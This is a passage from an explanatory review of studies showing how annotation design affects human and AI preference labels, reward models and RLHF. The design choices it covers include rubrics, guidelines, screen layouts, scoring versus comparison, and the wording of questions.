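The 31-point difference is probably larger than it would be on ordinary data, because the benchmark deliberately favours difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer is longer, is better formatted or sounds more confident. The experiment also didn't test raters without a rubric, so it can't show whether Gemini's rubrics made them worse than they would have been unaided.

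*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did include judgments without a rubric. A Claude model wrote legal documents at three intended levels of quality, and 51 lawyers either scored them with expert-written rubrics or chose the better of two without a rubric. Lawyers choosing without a rubric preferred the document of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. Rubric scores ranked it higher 54.2% of the time, with ties counting as half. When the researchers compared documents one criterion at a time, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties, so scores on most criteria didn't reflect the intended difference in quality.

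This comparison doesn't establish that lawyers judge better without a rubric, because the better documents also tended to be longer. When the researchers reversed which document was longer in 300 further comparisons, they estimated that about 66% of the advantage over chance in the lawyers' free choices was associated with length. Part of that may be legitimate, since thorough legal analysis takes space, but a rubric that ignores length might also have kept the lawyers from using it as a shortcut. The lawyers also gave scores in one condition and made choices in the other, and the form of a question, like its wording, can change a judgment by itself.

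### Agreement shows that raters followed the rules

Developers often want raters to copy the instructions. A company that enforces a content policy needs labels that apply the policy, whatever the raters think of it. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call this prescriptive annotation in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They contrast it with descriptive annotation, which records what raters themselves believe, and consider both legitimate as long as a dataset's creators choose which one they want.

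Their experiment shows how strongly guidelines can affect labels. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups, and everyone labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The table includes Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely.

| What the raters received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
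|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| A question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not improve agreement, but the detailed guidelines nearly eliminated disagreement. A developer would be wrong to present the resulting labels as evidence of what people find hateful, because the raters were mostly applying someone else's definition. Guidelines that left out an important kind of hatred would produce an equally high kappa if raters applied them consistently.

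A similar thing happens when AI models do the judging. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying a rubric made AI judges of text summaries agree more with one another but did not detectably change how much they agreed with human experts.

A rubric can also determine what a test measures. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) evaluates reward models on pairs of legal answers. Annotators with legal knowledge wrote rubrics, and the answers were scored automatically, with a language model applying the rubrics wherever a simple rule wouldn't do. People then checked each pair against the same rubrics, and the benchmark includes only the pairs on which the person and the automatic score agreed. This should remove many careless errors. But if a rubric omits something that matters to a client, neither check is likely to catch the omission, and a reward model trained with similar rubrics would lose no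 points for the same omission.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), however, reports that reward models improved substantially on every benchmark tested when their training data was well structured, verified and guided by clear annotation protocols. In early experiments, models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant cues such as formatting. Consistent instructions may therefore keep models from learning some of these cues, even as they impose a standard. It is hard to say how much of the gain came from the instructions, because the data was also verified.

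### Models trained under two sets of instructions

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether models absorb the effect of instructions, using labels on images and comments instead of preferences between chatbot answers. They invented four codes of conduct, including a pet policy for an apartment building. Some participants saw a picture of a dog and ticked which of three features it had, without knowing about the policy. The researchers counted the dog as a violation if it had any forbidden feature. Other participants read the policy and decided whether the dog broke it.

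Raters who ticked features produced more violations under all four codes than raters who judged violations directly. The two procedures should have given the same result, since the policy depended only on those features. With 20 people per item in each condition, the share finding a violation differed by about 10 percentage points on average for clothing and online comments, and by about 20 for meals and pets. Telling the raters who ticked features what the judgment was for did not eliminate the difference. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when accusing someone of breaking a rule, and see less harm in getting a description wrong.

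They then trained models on each set of labels and tested them on held-out judgments of whether the rule was broken. The models trained on ticked features were less accurate and predicted too many violations, although the difference was less certain for comments, where results varied a lot between training runs. On average, the loss in accuracy was as large as from corrupting 20–40% of the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the data. For comments, training the small model on direct judgments gained 5.5 points, compared with 2.1 from using a larger model with the feature labels.

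Testing on more features ticked through the same process would have missed this loss. The result also matters for rubric scoring, which likewise reaches a verdict by adding up answers to small questions. Developers who use rubrics can compare the totals with raters' direct verdicts on the same items.

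## Screen layout: one tweet labelled through five designs

Two rating screens can present the same definitions and questions yet produce different labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested this by collecting labels for the same tweets through five screen layouts. They trained separate models on the labels from each layout, then tested every model on the labels from every layout. The paper's title refers to how labels, and the models trained on them, depend on how researchers collect the labels.

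The raters judged tweets one at a time rather than choosing between chatbot answers, so the study applies to preference labels only by analogy. But it is one of the few experiments that trace the effects of a collection condition from the labels to the trained models and their test results.

### Five ways to ask two questions

The researchers took 3,000 tweets from an existing collection and asked annotators whether each contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language; a tweet could contain both. The instructions defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a group or is meant to humiliate its members, and offensive language as highly offensive language that does not meet that definition.

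In November and December 2022, 917 people in the United States labelled tweets through Prolific, a crowdwork platform, for a fixed hourly wage. The researchers assigned them to the layouts at random. Nearly all of them labelled 50 tweets, and each tweet got three sets of labels per layout, or 15 in total. After the researchers dropped some corrupted data, 44,900 sets remained. The table shows how often raters applied each label.

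| Layout | How the questions appeared | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both on one screen, select all that apply | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| B | Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| C | Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| D | All 50 tweets for hate speech, then the same 50 for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| E | All 50 tweets for offensive language, then the same 50 for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

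Layout A produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is also the most common layout in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks. Some raters may have been satisficing, ticking one box and moving on even when both applied. Seeing the two categories side by side may also have made raters think harder about the difference and pick only one. The data can't separate these explanations. The hate-speech option always came first on layout A's list, and the researchers write that they should have added a sixth layout with the order reversed.

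Raters also tended to apply a label less often when its question came second. The largest difference was between D and E, where the share of tweets labelled offensive was 4.6 points lower if raters had already been through all 50 tweets once. Kern and colleagues suggest these raters were tired or bored. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) found that raters applied both labels slightly less often as they moved through a batch.

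Some of the differences in the table could be due to chance, because each layout had its own group of about 180 raters, and some people are stricter than others. If all the labels were independent, the typical chance error in a layout's hate-speech share would be about half a point. But if any two labels from the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, then with 50 labels per rater the variance is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 times as large. The typical error rises to about 1.2 points for one layout and 1.7 points for the difference between two. The 6.7-point difference in hate speech between A and D is about four times the typical error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 1.4-point difference between B and C is smaller than the typical error.

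Kern and colleagues report that the difference between B and C is statistically significant, with a t-statistic of 5.93. That figure is hard to reconcile with the published shares, which give a t-statistic of about 2 even if every label is treated as independent. The evidence that layout matters therefore comes mainly from the larger differences.

The choice of tweets probably made these differences larger than they would be on ordinary data. The researchers selected tweets based on labels from an earlier group of raters, who had disagreed about 64% of the ones chosen. Screen layout has the most room to influence judgments when tweets are this hard to classify. The experiment also can't show which layout produced the most accurate labels, because there is no independent answer to whether these tweets are hateful.

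### Testing every model on every layout

The researchers set aside 750 tweets for testing and used the other 2,250 for training. For each layout and each question, they trained BERT, a small language model then commonly used to classify text, on that layout's labels. They repeated the training ten times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

They then scored each layout's models on test labels from all five layouts. The results form a grid for each question, with a row for each training layout and a column for each test layout. Each score is a balanced accuracy, which is the average of the model's accuracy on positive labels and its accuracy on negative labels, so a model can't score well by always giving the more common answer.

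A low row means that labels from one layout produce weaker models, whichever layout's labels they are tested on. A low column means that one layout's labels are hard for any of the models to predict. In the five diagonal cells, the training and test labels come from the same layout, as they do with a same-process test set. If each model had learned the habits of its own layout, the diagonal scores would be higher than expected from their rows and columns, as in the invented example of hurried raters.

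Kern and colleagues did not find this pattern. Models did no better on test labels from the layout they were trained on than on labels from the other layouts. The experiment therefore doesn't clearly show a model learning the effects of its layout and a test with labels from the same layout failing to reveal them.

The columns differed, especially for offensive language. Models scored lower than average on layout A's offensive-language labels, and lower on D's than on E's. For hate speech, they scored highest on layout A's labels. The tweets and the models were the same in every column, so the differences come entirely from the test labels. A developer who tested only on layout A's labels would have reported better hate-speech detection and worse offensive-language detection than one who tested the same models on the other layouts' labels.

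One likely reason is that raters disagreed more under some layouts. The test sets kept all three labels for each tweet, so if two raters called a tweet hateful and one didn't, even the best prediction could match only two of the three. A layout that makes raters less consistent therefore lowers the highest score any model can reach. This does little harm when a developer compares models on the same labels, but if the layout changes between one year's test and the next, an apparent improvement in the model could be due to the new layout.

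Differences between the rows were smaller. On a test set that combined all five layouts, the models trained on layout A had a balanced accuracy of 77.2% for offensive language, and those trained on the other layouts scored between 79.2% and 80.2%. For hate speech, scores ranged from 68.1% for layout C to 70.4% for layout B.

Kern and colleagues also measured how well the models ranked the tweets, using the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so it doesn't depend on the cutoff for applying a label. By this measure the columns still differed strikingly, but the differences between rows were less pronounced. The layout of the training labels may therefore have affected how readily models applied a label more than how they ranked the tweets.

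Averaging over ten training runs removes most of the luck in training, but not the luck in which raters used which layout. A strict group of raters would affect the row and column for their layout in every run. The researchers also trained an LSTM, an older kind of network, and its lowest score for offensive language was with layout D, not A. This is a reason not to read much into layout A's last place, though a weak one, because the LSTM table repeats a set of BERT's figures.

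The researchers also trained models on increasing amounts of data. The layout made little difference for offensive language, but for hate speech, models trained on layout E's labels needed more data at first to reach an acceptable score. Each score comes from a single model, so small differences mean little.

### Why the diagonal might not stand out

The lack of an advantage on the diagonal is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the advantage can be small even when each model learns its own layout's labels well. Suppose that layout D makes raters 7 percentage points more likely than layout A to call any given tweet hateful, and that each model perfectly predicts the majority view under its own layout. The models then differ only on tweets that between 43% and 50% of layout-A raters call hateful. On these tweets, the A model matches layout A's labels an average of only 7 points more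 often than the D model does. If these tweets make up a tenth of the test set, the A model's overall advantage is 0.7 points.

An advantage this small would be hard to detect with 750 tweets, even if both models had fully learned the effects of their layouts. The advantage would be easier to detect if layout had a large effect on one recognisable kind of tweet, as hurry had on pairs with a short accurate answer. The grid is therefore evidence against large effects concentrated in one kind of tweet, but not against a small general shift in how readily the models apply a label.

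A small shift can still matter in RLHF, because training a chatbot against a reward model can enlarge it, as in the bread example. Nobody did this training with labels from the five layouts, so it is unknown whether their effects would grow in the same way.

### Do the models disagree as much as the raters?

Comparing the models' predictions directly is another way to look for an effect, and it doesn't require deciding which labels are right. Kern and colleagues took the majority label for each tweet under each layout and measured how well these labels agreed across layouts. They then did the same with the test-set predictions of models trained on each layout's labels. The table shows the average and range of Krippendorff's alpha over the ten pairs of layouts. Alpha measures agreement on the same scale as Fleiss' kappa.

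| What is compared across layouts | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' majority labels | 0.69 (0.63–0.74) | 0.53 (0.48–0.60) |
| Models' predictions | 0.81 (0.68–0.90) | 0.79 (0.75–0.84) |

The models agreed with one another more than the raters did, especially about hate speech. Training should raise agreement even if the models have absorbed the effect of the layout, because it averages out much of the random disagreement. One rater having a bad day can change a majority vote among three, while a model's prediction draws on thousands of labels from many people. The higher agreement therefore doesn't show that training removed most of the effect of layout.

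Layouts A and E differ in a way the averages don't show. For offensive language, layout A's labels were the most unusual, agreeing with the other layouts' labels at 0.65 on average, compared with 0.72 among the other four. The gap was wider for the models, where those trained on layout A agreed with the rest at 0.71 on average, compared with 0.88 among the rest. For hate speech, layout E's labels were the most unusual, agreeing with the others at 0.49, compared with 0.56 among the other four, but its models barely differed from the rest (0.78 compared with 0.80).

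Layout A's offensive-language models are the study's best evidence that a layout affected what a model learned, but they may disagree with the other layouts' models only because they were less stable. Comparing two models trained on layout A's labels with different random seeds would test this. If they also agreed at only about 0.71, layout A's low agreement with the other layouts would not be evidence that layout mattered. The researchers had ten such models for each layout, but they don't report how well these agreed.

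The labels lack a baseline of this kind too. An agreement of 0.53 on hate speech would be striking if two groups using the same layout agreed at 0.80, but not if they also agreed at 0.53. Raters are likely to disagree considerably even when they all use the same layout. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* points out that passing influences such as distraction can lead the same person to label the same item differently on two occasions.

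An analyst should still be able to calculate a baseline for the labels, because the data is public as *Tweet Annotation Sensitivity Experiment 2*. Each tweet has only three labels per layout, too few to split into two groups with a majority label each, but the analyst could compare individual raters instead. If two people using the same layout agree no more often than two people using different layouts, the layout explains little of the disagreement about particular tweets, though it could still slightly change the overall share of positive labels.

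Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) provide such a baseline in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, but for AI labellers. They had seven language models label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs, three times per design. The designs varied in whether the two questions came together or separately, whether tweets came one at a time or in groups of six, and whether the model had to state its confidence. The median kappa was 0.91 when a model repeated the same design and 0.76 when the design changed. The drop is good evidence that the designs changed the labels by more than random variation would.

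The 0.91 figure can't serve as the missing baseline for people, because one model repeating a task is far more consistent than a fresh group of strangers would be. An effect may also run in opposite directions for people and models. Reiter and colleagues calculate from the earlier data that putting both questions on one screen lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by about 6 points. Putting both questions in one prompt raised the language models' share by 2.7 points.

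Reiter and colleagues also compare how much the shares vary for people and for language models. For people, the standard deviation across the five layouts was 3.3 points for offensive language and 2.7 for hate speech. For language models, it was 4.6 and 5.1 points across the six designs that didn't ask for confidence. The comparison is only rough because these designs differed from the human layouts. The human figures also include any chance differences between the raters who used each layout. They trained no models on the new labels, so they can't show whether the differences would carry over into training.

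### When marking an error takes more work

Under layouts B to E, raters did about the same amount of work whatever they answered. Some screens make one answer more work than another, for example by asking a follow-up question only if the rater reports a problem. Survey researchers know that respondents learn to avoid answers that lead to more questions.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this on people who check an AI system's work, an increasingly common way to produce training data. They recruited 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States and showed each one ten tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and the rater marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong.

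Half of the raters, chosen at random, had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect, while the others only had to mark it. The experiment also varied two other conditions independently, making eight groups. The first three figures were either all right or all wrong, depending on the group, to test whether early impressions of the AI lasted. Half of the raters could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, which had four wrong figures and three right ones.

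Raters who had to supply a value marked fewer figures as incorrect. The percentages below show the size of this effect and are calculated from regression coefficients in Beck's dissertation, which includes an earlier draft of the study. They apply to the regression's reference group, whose members had no chance of a bonus, saw three correct figures at the start, and belonged to the baseline category for age, sex and other characteristics.

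| | Only had to mark errors | Also had to supply the right value |
|---|---|---|
| Figures marked as incorrect | 55% | 51% |
| Right figures marked as incorrect | 37% | 32% |
| Wrong figures accepted | 32% | 34% |

The drops in the first two rows are statistically significant, but the rise in the last row is not. However, when Beck and colleagues compared the two halves of the sample directly, they report that the raters who had to supply a value missed more errors. There is therefore good evidence that extra work discourages people from reporting errors, but weaker evidence that it makes them miss more real ones.

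Raters who had to supply a value were 68% accurate, compared with 66% for the others. This small difference was statistically significant (p = 0.028) but disappeared in the regression. Based on the percentages in the table, the requirement led the average rater to raise about 0.16 fewer false alarms and miss about 0.09 more errors over seven tables. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see no problem, or even a slight improvement, although the mistakes had shifted towards accepting the AI's suggestions.

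That shift could matter for training, because false alarms and missed errors affect a dataset differently. When a rater accepts a wrong figure, the AI's mistake becomes a label. If the AI keeps making the same kind of mistake, the labels will contain it repeatedly, and a model trained on them can learn it. Beck and colleagues trained no models, so this last step is a prediction. They also had no group that worked without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much the suggestions themselves influenced people.

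Neither the quality of the first three figures nor the bonus had a consistent effect. The kind of mistake the AI had made mattered far more than any of the three conditions. Raters caught 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they had to catch by applying the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. One correct figure was so hard to verify that only 21% of raters accepted it. The scored tables included only three correct figures, so the rate of false alarms may depend heavily on which tables the researchers chose.

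Raters' attitudes to AI also made more difference than the extra typing. Some participants had answered a survey about AI a week or more before the task. In the regression, those who viewed AI less favourably than the median missed 32% of the errors, and the more favourable half missed 39%, with other characteristics held at their reference values. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about the participants may explain the difference.

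A rating screen for chatbot answers can create the same imbalance, for example by asking for a written reason only when a rater marks an answer as unsafe. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of raters look for errors and another group correct them, so that raters don't make extra work for themselves by reporting an error.

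## Asking for a score, a choice or a particular comparison

The five layouts in the tweet experiment all asked the same two questions, but developers who collect feedback on chatbots must also choose a feedback protocol, the form in which they request a judgment. Raters can score each answer, choose between two answers, rank several, or fill in a rubric. Developers can in principle convert scores into choices by assuming that a rater who gives answer A a 5 and answer B a 4 would pick A in a direct comparison. The preference reversals that Slovic reviewed are a reason to doubt this assumption, and researchers have since tested it on chatbot answers.

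### The same answers, scored and compared

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, took 500 pairs of answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot. Some crowdworkers scored single answers from 1 to 7. Others saw both answers in a pair and either chose one or marked them as equal. Everyone received the same guidance, which listed accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. Four workers judged each item, and the researchers combined three of the four judgments, picked at random. They then checked whether the answer with the higher score also won the direct comparison.

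The two protocols gave different results for 59.4% of the pairs. (The paper's introduction gives 58% for people, but its results table shows that 58% is the figure for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that did the same tasks.) The table shows the percentage of pairs with each combination of results.

| | Equal in the comparison | First answer chosen | Second answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
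| First answer scored higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second answer scored higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreement involves ties. For 45% of the pairs, one protocol produced a tie and the other a winner. The protocols produced opposite winners for 14%.

Scores tied more often than comparisons (41% of pairs against 31%), partly because of the study's design. About 80% of the scores were above 4, so most answers fell on the same three points of the scale. The combined scores in the paper's examples are also whole numbers, so scores of 4, 4 and 5 became a 4. Workers making comparisons, however, saw an on-screen instruction to use the "equal" button sparingly.

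Even allowing for ties, the two sets of results were only loosely related. They agreed on 40.6% of the pairs, while two unrelated sets with the same row and column totals would agree on 33%. When both protocols produced a winner, the winner was the same 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

One group of 13 people did the scoring and a different group of 13 did the comparing. The disagreement therefore reflects differences between the two groups and people's ordinary inconsistency on close calls, as well as the effect of the protocol.

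Scoring is especially sensitive to who does it. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts made aesthetic judgments on a five-point scale. One expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of scores at the ends of the scale ranged from 10% to 81% across experts. The experts agreed with one another more when they compared items in pairs. In Bansal and colleagues' printed examples, different people seem to have scored the two answers in a pair. If a strict worker scores A and a lenient one scores B, B can get the higher score even if both workers would choose A.

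Bansal and colleagues checked whether the result depended on which three of the four workers they used. The disagreement rate varied little, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. But any two sets of three workers drawn from the same four share at least two people, so this is weak evidence of what a new group would do.

A better baseline would be how often people's judgments disagree when the protocol stays the same. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides a rough estimate from participants who judged the same pairs of chatbot answers in two sessions. In 75 comparisons, they preferred one answer in the first session, and they preferred it again in 68.0% of those comparisons in the second. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called the answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

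That 68% is barely higher than the 66% in Bansal and colleagues' data, even though it compares people's answers with their own under the same protocol. The comparison is rough, because the answers being judged were different and a switch to "about the same" counted as a disagreement in the 68% but not in the 66%. Still, people's inconsistency alone might produce about as many reversals as Bansal and colleagues found. Their human data is good evidence that scores and choices from different people aren't interchangeable, but weak evidence that the protocol is the reason.

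The results for GPT-3.5 avoid part of this problem, because one model did both tasks at a setting that removes most randomness. Its answers on the two tasks still disagreed for 58% of the pairs. Only 9% were reversals, though, and many of the ties arose because the researchers showed GPT-3.5 each pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever its choice changed.

In a smaller follow-up, workers explained their judgments. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, using the word "peeling" and following a long list of rules. Neither answer obeyed the rules. Workers who scored the answers gave the first a 4 and the second a 2, complaining that the second was too long and had no blank. But two of the three workers who compared the answers chose the second, and one of them called the first "kind of boring in comparison". Perhaps scoring makes people check an answer against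 the instructions, while comparing makes them notice which answer is more appealing. However, the paper's abstract describes a pattern closer to the opposite, in which scorers favoured dense answers and choosers favoured accuracy. The direction of any general difference is therefore unclear.

### Training and testing with the same protocol

Bansal and colleagues then looked at how the protocol affects a trained model. They had too few human labels for this, so they used labels from GPT-3.5 to train two reward models, one on 24,600 scores and the other on 46,500 comparisons. They removed ties from the comparisons because this kind of Bradley–Terry model can't use them.

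For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca generated 64 answers and each reward model picked the answer it rated highest. People then judged these picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, either by choosing between the two or by scoring each one. A tie counted as half a win. When people chose directly, the win rate was 33.9% for a randomly picked Alpaca answer, 39.2% for an answer picked by the score-trained reward model, and 45.1% for one picked by the comparison-trained model. The table shows the gains over random picking under both ways of judging.

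| How people judged the answers | Reward model trained on scores | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Direct choice | +5.3 points | +11.2 points |
| Scores from 1 to 7 | +5.0 points | +4.3 points |

A developer who tested by direct choice would conclude that comparison data is about twice as useful as scores, while one who tested with scores would see little difference between the two.

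A model can have an advantage on a test that uses the same feedback protocol as its training, because raters may weigh qualities differently when they score answers than when they choose between them. Suppose raters care about liveliness and obedience to the instructions. When they score, they give obedience twice the weight of liveliness, and when they choose, they do the reverse. Answer X has 3 points for obedience and 1 for liveliness, and answer Y has 2 for each. Under the scoring weights, X gets 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 and Y gets 6. Under the choosing weights, X gets 3 + 2 × 1 = 5 and Y gets 6. A reward model trained on scores will pick X, one trained on choices will pick Y, and each will do better on the test that uses its own protocol.

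If a reward model has learned a protocol's weights exactly, no other way of picking answers from any given pool can get a higher average score by those weights. Models trained on labels from the five tweet layouts had no such advantage on labels from their own layout.

The human results are only suggestive. With 553 prompts, chance error in each win rate is about two points, so the score-trained model's 0.7-point lead under scoring could easily be luck. The comparison-trained model's 5.9-point lead under direct choice is harder to explain by chance.

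The pattern was clearer when the researchers replaced the reward models with RoBERTa-Large, a smaller network, and used GPT-3.5 as the judge. The score-trained model then won 47.7% to 42.0% when GPT-3.5 scored the answers, and the comparison-trained model won 47.3% to 43.9% when GPT-3.5 chose between them directly. The pattern also held when the researchers converted the scores into comparisons and trained both reward models with the same formula, so the difference seems to come from the labels. But when they trained Alpaca itself on the selected answers, the differences shrank to about one point in each direction.

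GPT-3.5 judged these follow-ups and had also produced the training labels, so its own preferences could have helped both models. The human judgments are more informative because the human judges shared only the protocol with the training data. However, the study trained no reward models on human labels, so it did not test whether human scores and human choices would lead to the same split.

### Which differences each protocol picks up

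If scores and choices reward different things, a developer needs to know what each rewards. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, using four open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters as judges. They told a model to rewrite answers to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing the factual content or correcting any errors.

In one experiment, researchers recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, rewrote the losing answer, and asked again. The rewritten answer won about 35% of the time when the judge compared the two directly, but only 9% when it scored each separately. In another experiment, judges had to consider only whether the answers followed the prompt's formatting rules, and both answers followed all of them. The judges gave both answers the same score in 85–93% of pairs when scoring them separately, but declared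 a tie in only 2–7% when comparing them directly, even though the judging instructions allowed ties.

Scoring produces so many ties that its results would rarely change anyway, so the low figure for scores might reflect insensitivity more than good judgment. A further test, in which one answer broke one or more formatting rules, makes this explanation less likely. Both protocols usually identified the better answer. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, accuracy fell sharply for direct comparisons but stayed about the same for scores. The difference was largest when the worse answer broke only one or two rules.

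However, not every change of verdict was a mistake. The open-ended questions behind the 35% figure had no correct answer, and a judge asked for an overall preference may reasonably care about tone. The experiment also used no human raters.

Results from lawyers who judged AI-written documents seem to support the opposite conclusion. The lawyers identified the document of higher intended quality more often by choosing than by scoring with a rubric. The advantage grew when Yang and colleagues pooled the lawyers' judgments. The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for choices and 0.150 for rubric scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

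Pooling choices magnifies a small advantage in accuracy. The study had about 17 choices for each task and pair of quality levels. If each choice were independently right 66.9% of the time, the lawyers' average, the majority of 17 would be right about 93% of the time. The majority would be right about 64% of the time if each were right 54.2% of the time, the rate for rubric scores. A reward model pools labels in a similar way, so it can learn a reliable ranking from unreliable choices. But pooling strengthens a shared bias just as effectively, and the lawyers' choices partly followed the documents' length.

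Choosing was also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes per judgment, compared with 4.7 minutes using a rubric. Yang and colleagues note that some of the time saved may reflect shortcuts such as favouring the longer document. When they had eight AI models do the same tasks, all eight recovered the intended order better by choosing than by scoring.

The two studies are compatible if direct comparison makes judges more sensitive to differences of every kind. Noticing more differences usually helped with the lawyers' documents, which differed in depth, precision and completeness, among other things. Tripathi and colleagues' rewritten answers differed only in style, so noticing more differences made judgments worse. Which protocol works better would then depend on how the answers differ, and in RLHF that changes during training. Once a chatbot rarely makes obvious mistakes, a larger share of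 the differences between its answers may be in style, and direct comparisons could become more misleading than they were at the start.

When three or more answers are ranked, the preference between two of them can depend on the third. Tripathi and colleagues had Llama 3 models rank answers A, B and C, then replaced C with another answer, D. The order of A and B reversed in 7–17% of cases, more often when the replaced answer came first in the list. In 8–11% of cases, the same models preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C. A reward model that gives each answer one score can't reproduce a cycle of preferences, so its scores must contradict at least one of the labels.

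Some developers collect both scores and comparisons. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a workflow in which raters first score each answer against minimum requirements, such as factual grounding and safety, then compare the answers side by side for overall preference. This fits the evidence fairly well, because an attractive style is less likely to distract raters from a broken rule when they check for it separately. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), NVIDIA's researchers added comparisons to a dataset that already had scores, because no public dataset allowed a fair test of reward models trained on each kind of label. They then built a reward model that combines the two approaches. A developer with both kinds of label can also run the cross-condition test that Bansal and colleagues' results show is needed.

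### Changing how people choose in a driving game

In all these studies, it is hard to say which protocol came closer to what raters really wanted, because nobody knows what that was. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025; final version 2026) avoided this problem by telling participants what to want.

Participants learned to play a game in which a van drives across a grid. Players lose points for each move, earn points for coins, and earn 50 for reaching the destination. Hitting a sheep loses 50 points and ends the game. Participants then looked at pairs of short paths, usually three moves long, and said which they preferred. A learning algorithm estimated the value of everything in the game from these choices alone.

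To do this, the algorithm needs a preference model, an assumption about how people turn values into choices. The most common one uses the partial return, which is the total number of points earned along the path. An alternative uses regret, which is how much the path reduces the best total the driver could still achieve. In a game without chance,

regret = best total from the start − (points earned on the path + best total from where it ends)

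Suppose the van is five moves from the destination. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, each move subtracts 1 point, and a coin adds 1 point and disappears once collected. The best possible total is 50 − 5 = 45. Path A goes three moves in the wrong direction and collects a coin, while Path B goes three moves towards the destination.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 |
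| Best total from where the path ends | 50 − 8 = 42 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Regret | 45 − (−2 + 42) = 5 | 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0 |

Path A has the higher partial return, but Path B has less regret. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people choose A with probability σ(−2 − (−3)) = 73% if they compare partial returns, but with probability σ(0 − 5), which is less than 1%, if they compare regret. An algorithm that assumes partial return would therefore misinterpret the choice of someone who picked B because it was the sensible way to drive, and might infer that the coin had a negative value.

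When people's choices don't fit a preference model, researchers usually look for a more realistic model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to change people's choices to fit the model. They displayed the relevant figures next to each path, trained people to calculate and use them, or only reworded the question. The table shows how often participants chose the path that the target rule favours, with and without each change.

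| What the researchers changed | Target rule | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the figures | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displayed the figures | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Trained people in the rule | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Trained people in the rule | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Trained people, then used a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
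| Trained people, then used a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reworded the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Reworded the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying the figures had a large effect even though nobody told participants to use them. Developers couldn't do this in ordinary training, because they would already need to know the values that the algorithm is trying to learn. Training people is more practical, but the trained groups also saw a question that named the quantity, such as which path had the "highest score so far", so their results combine the effects of training and wording.

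The effect of training participants to follow regret did not carry over to a new game with spaceships and different point values. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because these participants found it harder to concentrate than those who had learned about partial return, and rated themselves worse at the calculation. They also had less room to improve, because untrained participants already followed regret 73% of the time.

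In the wording experiment, the neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path "has better immediate outcomes" moved choices towards partial return by about 10 points. Asking which "reflects better decision-making" had no clear effect. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, neither of two reworded questions significantly moved choices in the intended direction. One of them, meant to make people consider where the van ended up, moved choices significantly towards regret. Developers therefore can't assume that a question will have the effect they intend.

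The wording result for partial return is less certain than its reported significance suggests. Only nine people answered each version of the question, each making up to 50 choices, and the tests treated those choices as independent. If choices by the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the typical chance error in the 10-point difference would be about 8 points. The 22-point effect of training in partial return would still be convincing.

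The researchers also excluded many participants, mostly for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. They removed 33 of 60 in the wording experiment. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Exclusions this uneven can make randomly assigned groups differ, though it is unclear which way they would have shifted the results.

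### Better agreement with the rule, and a worse reward

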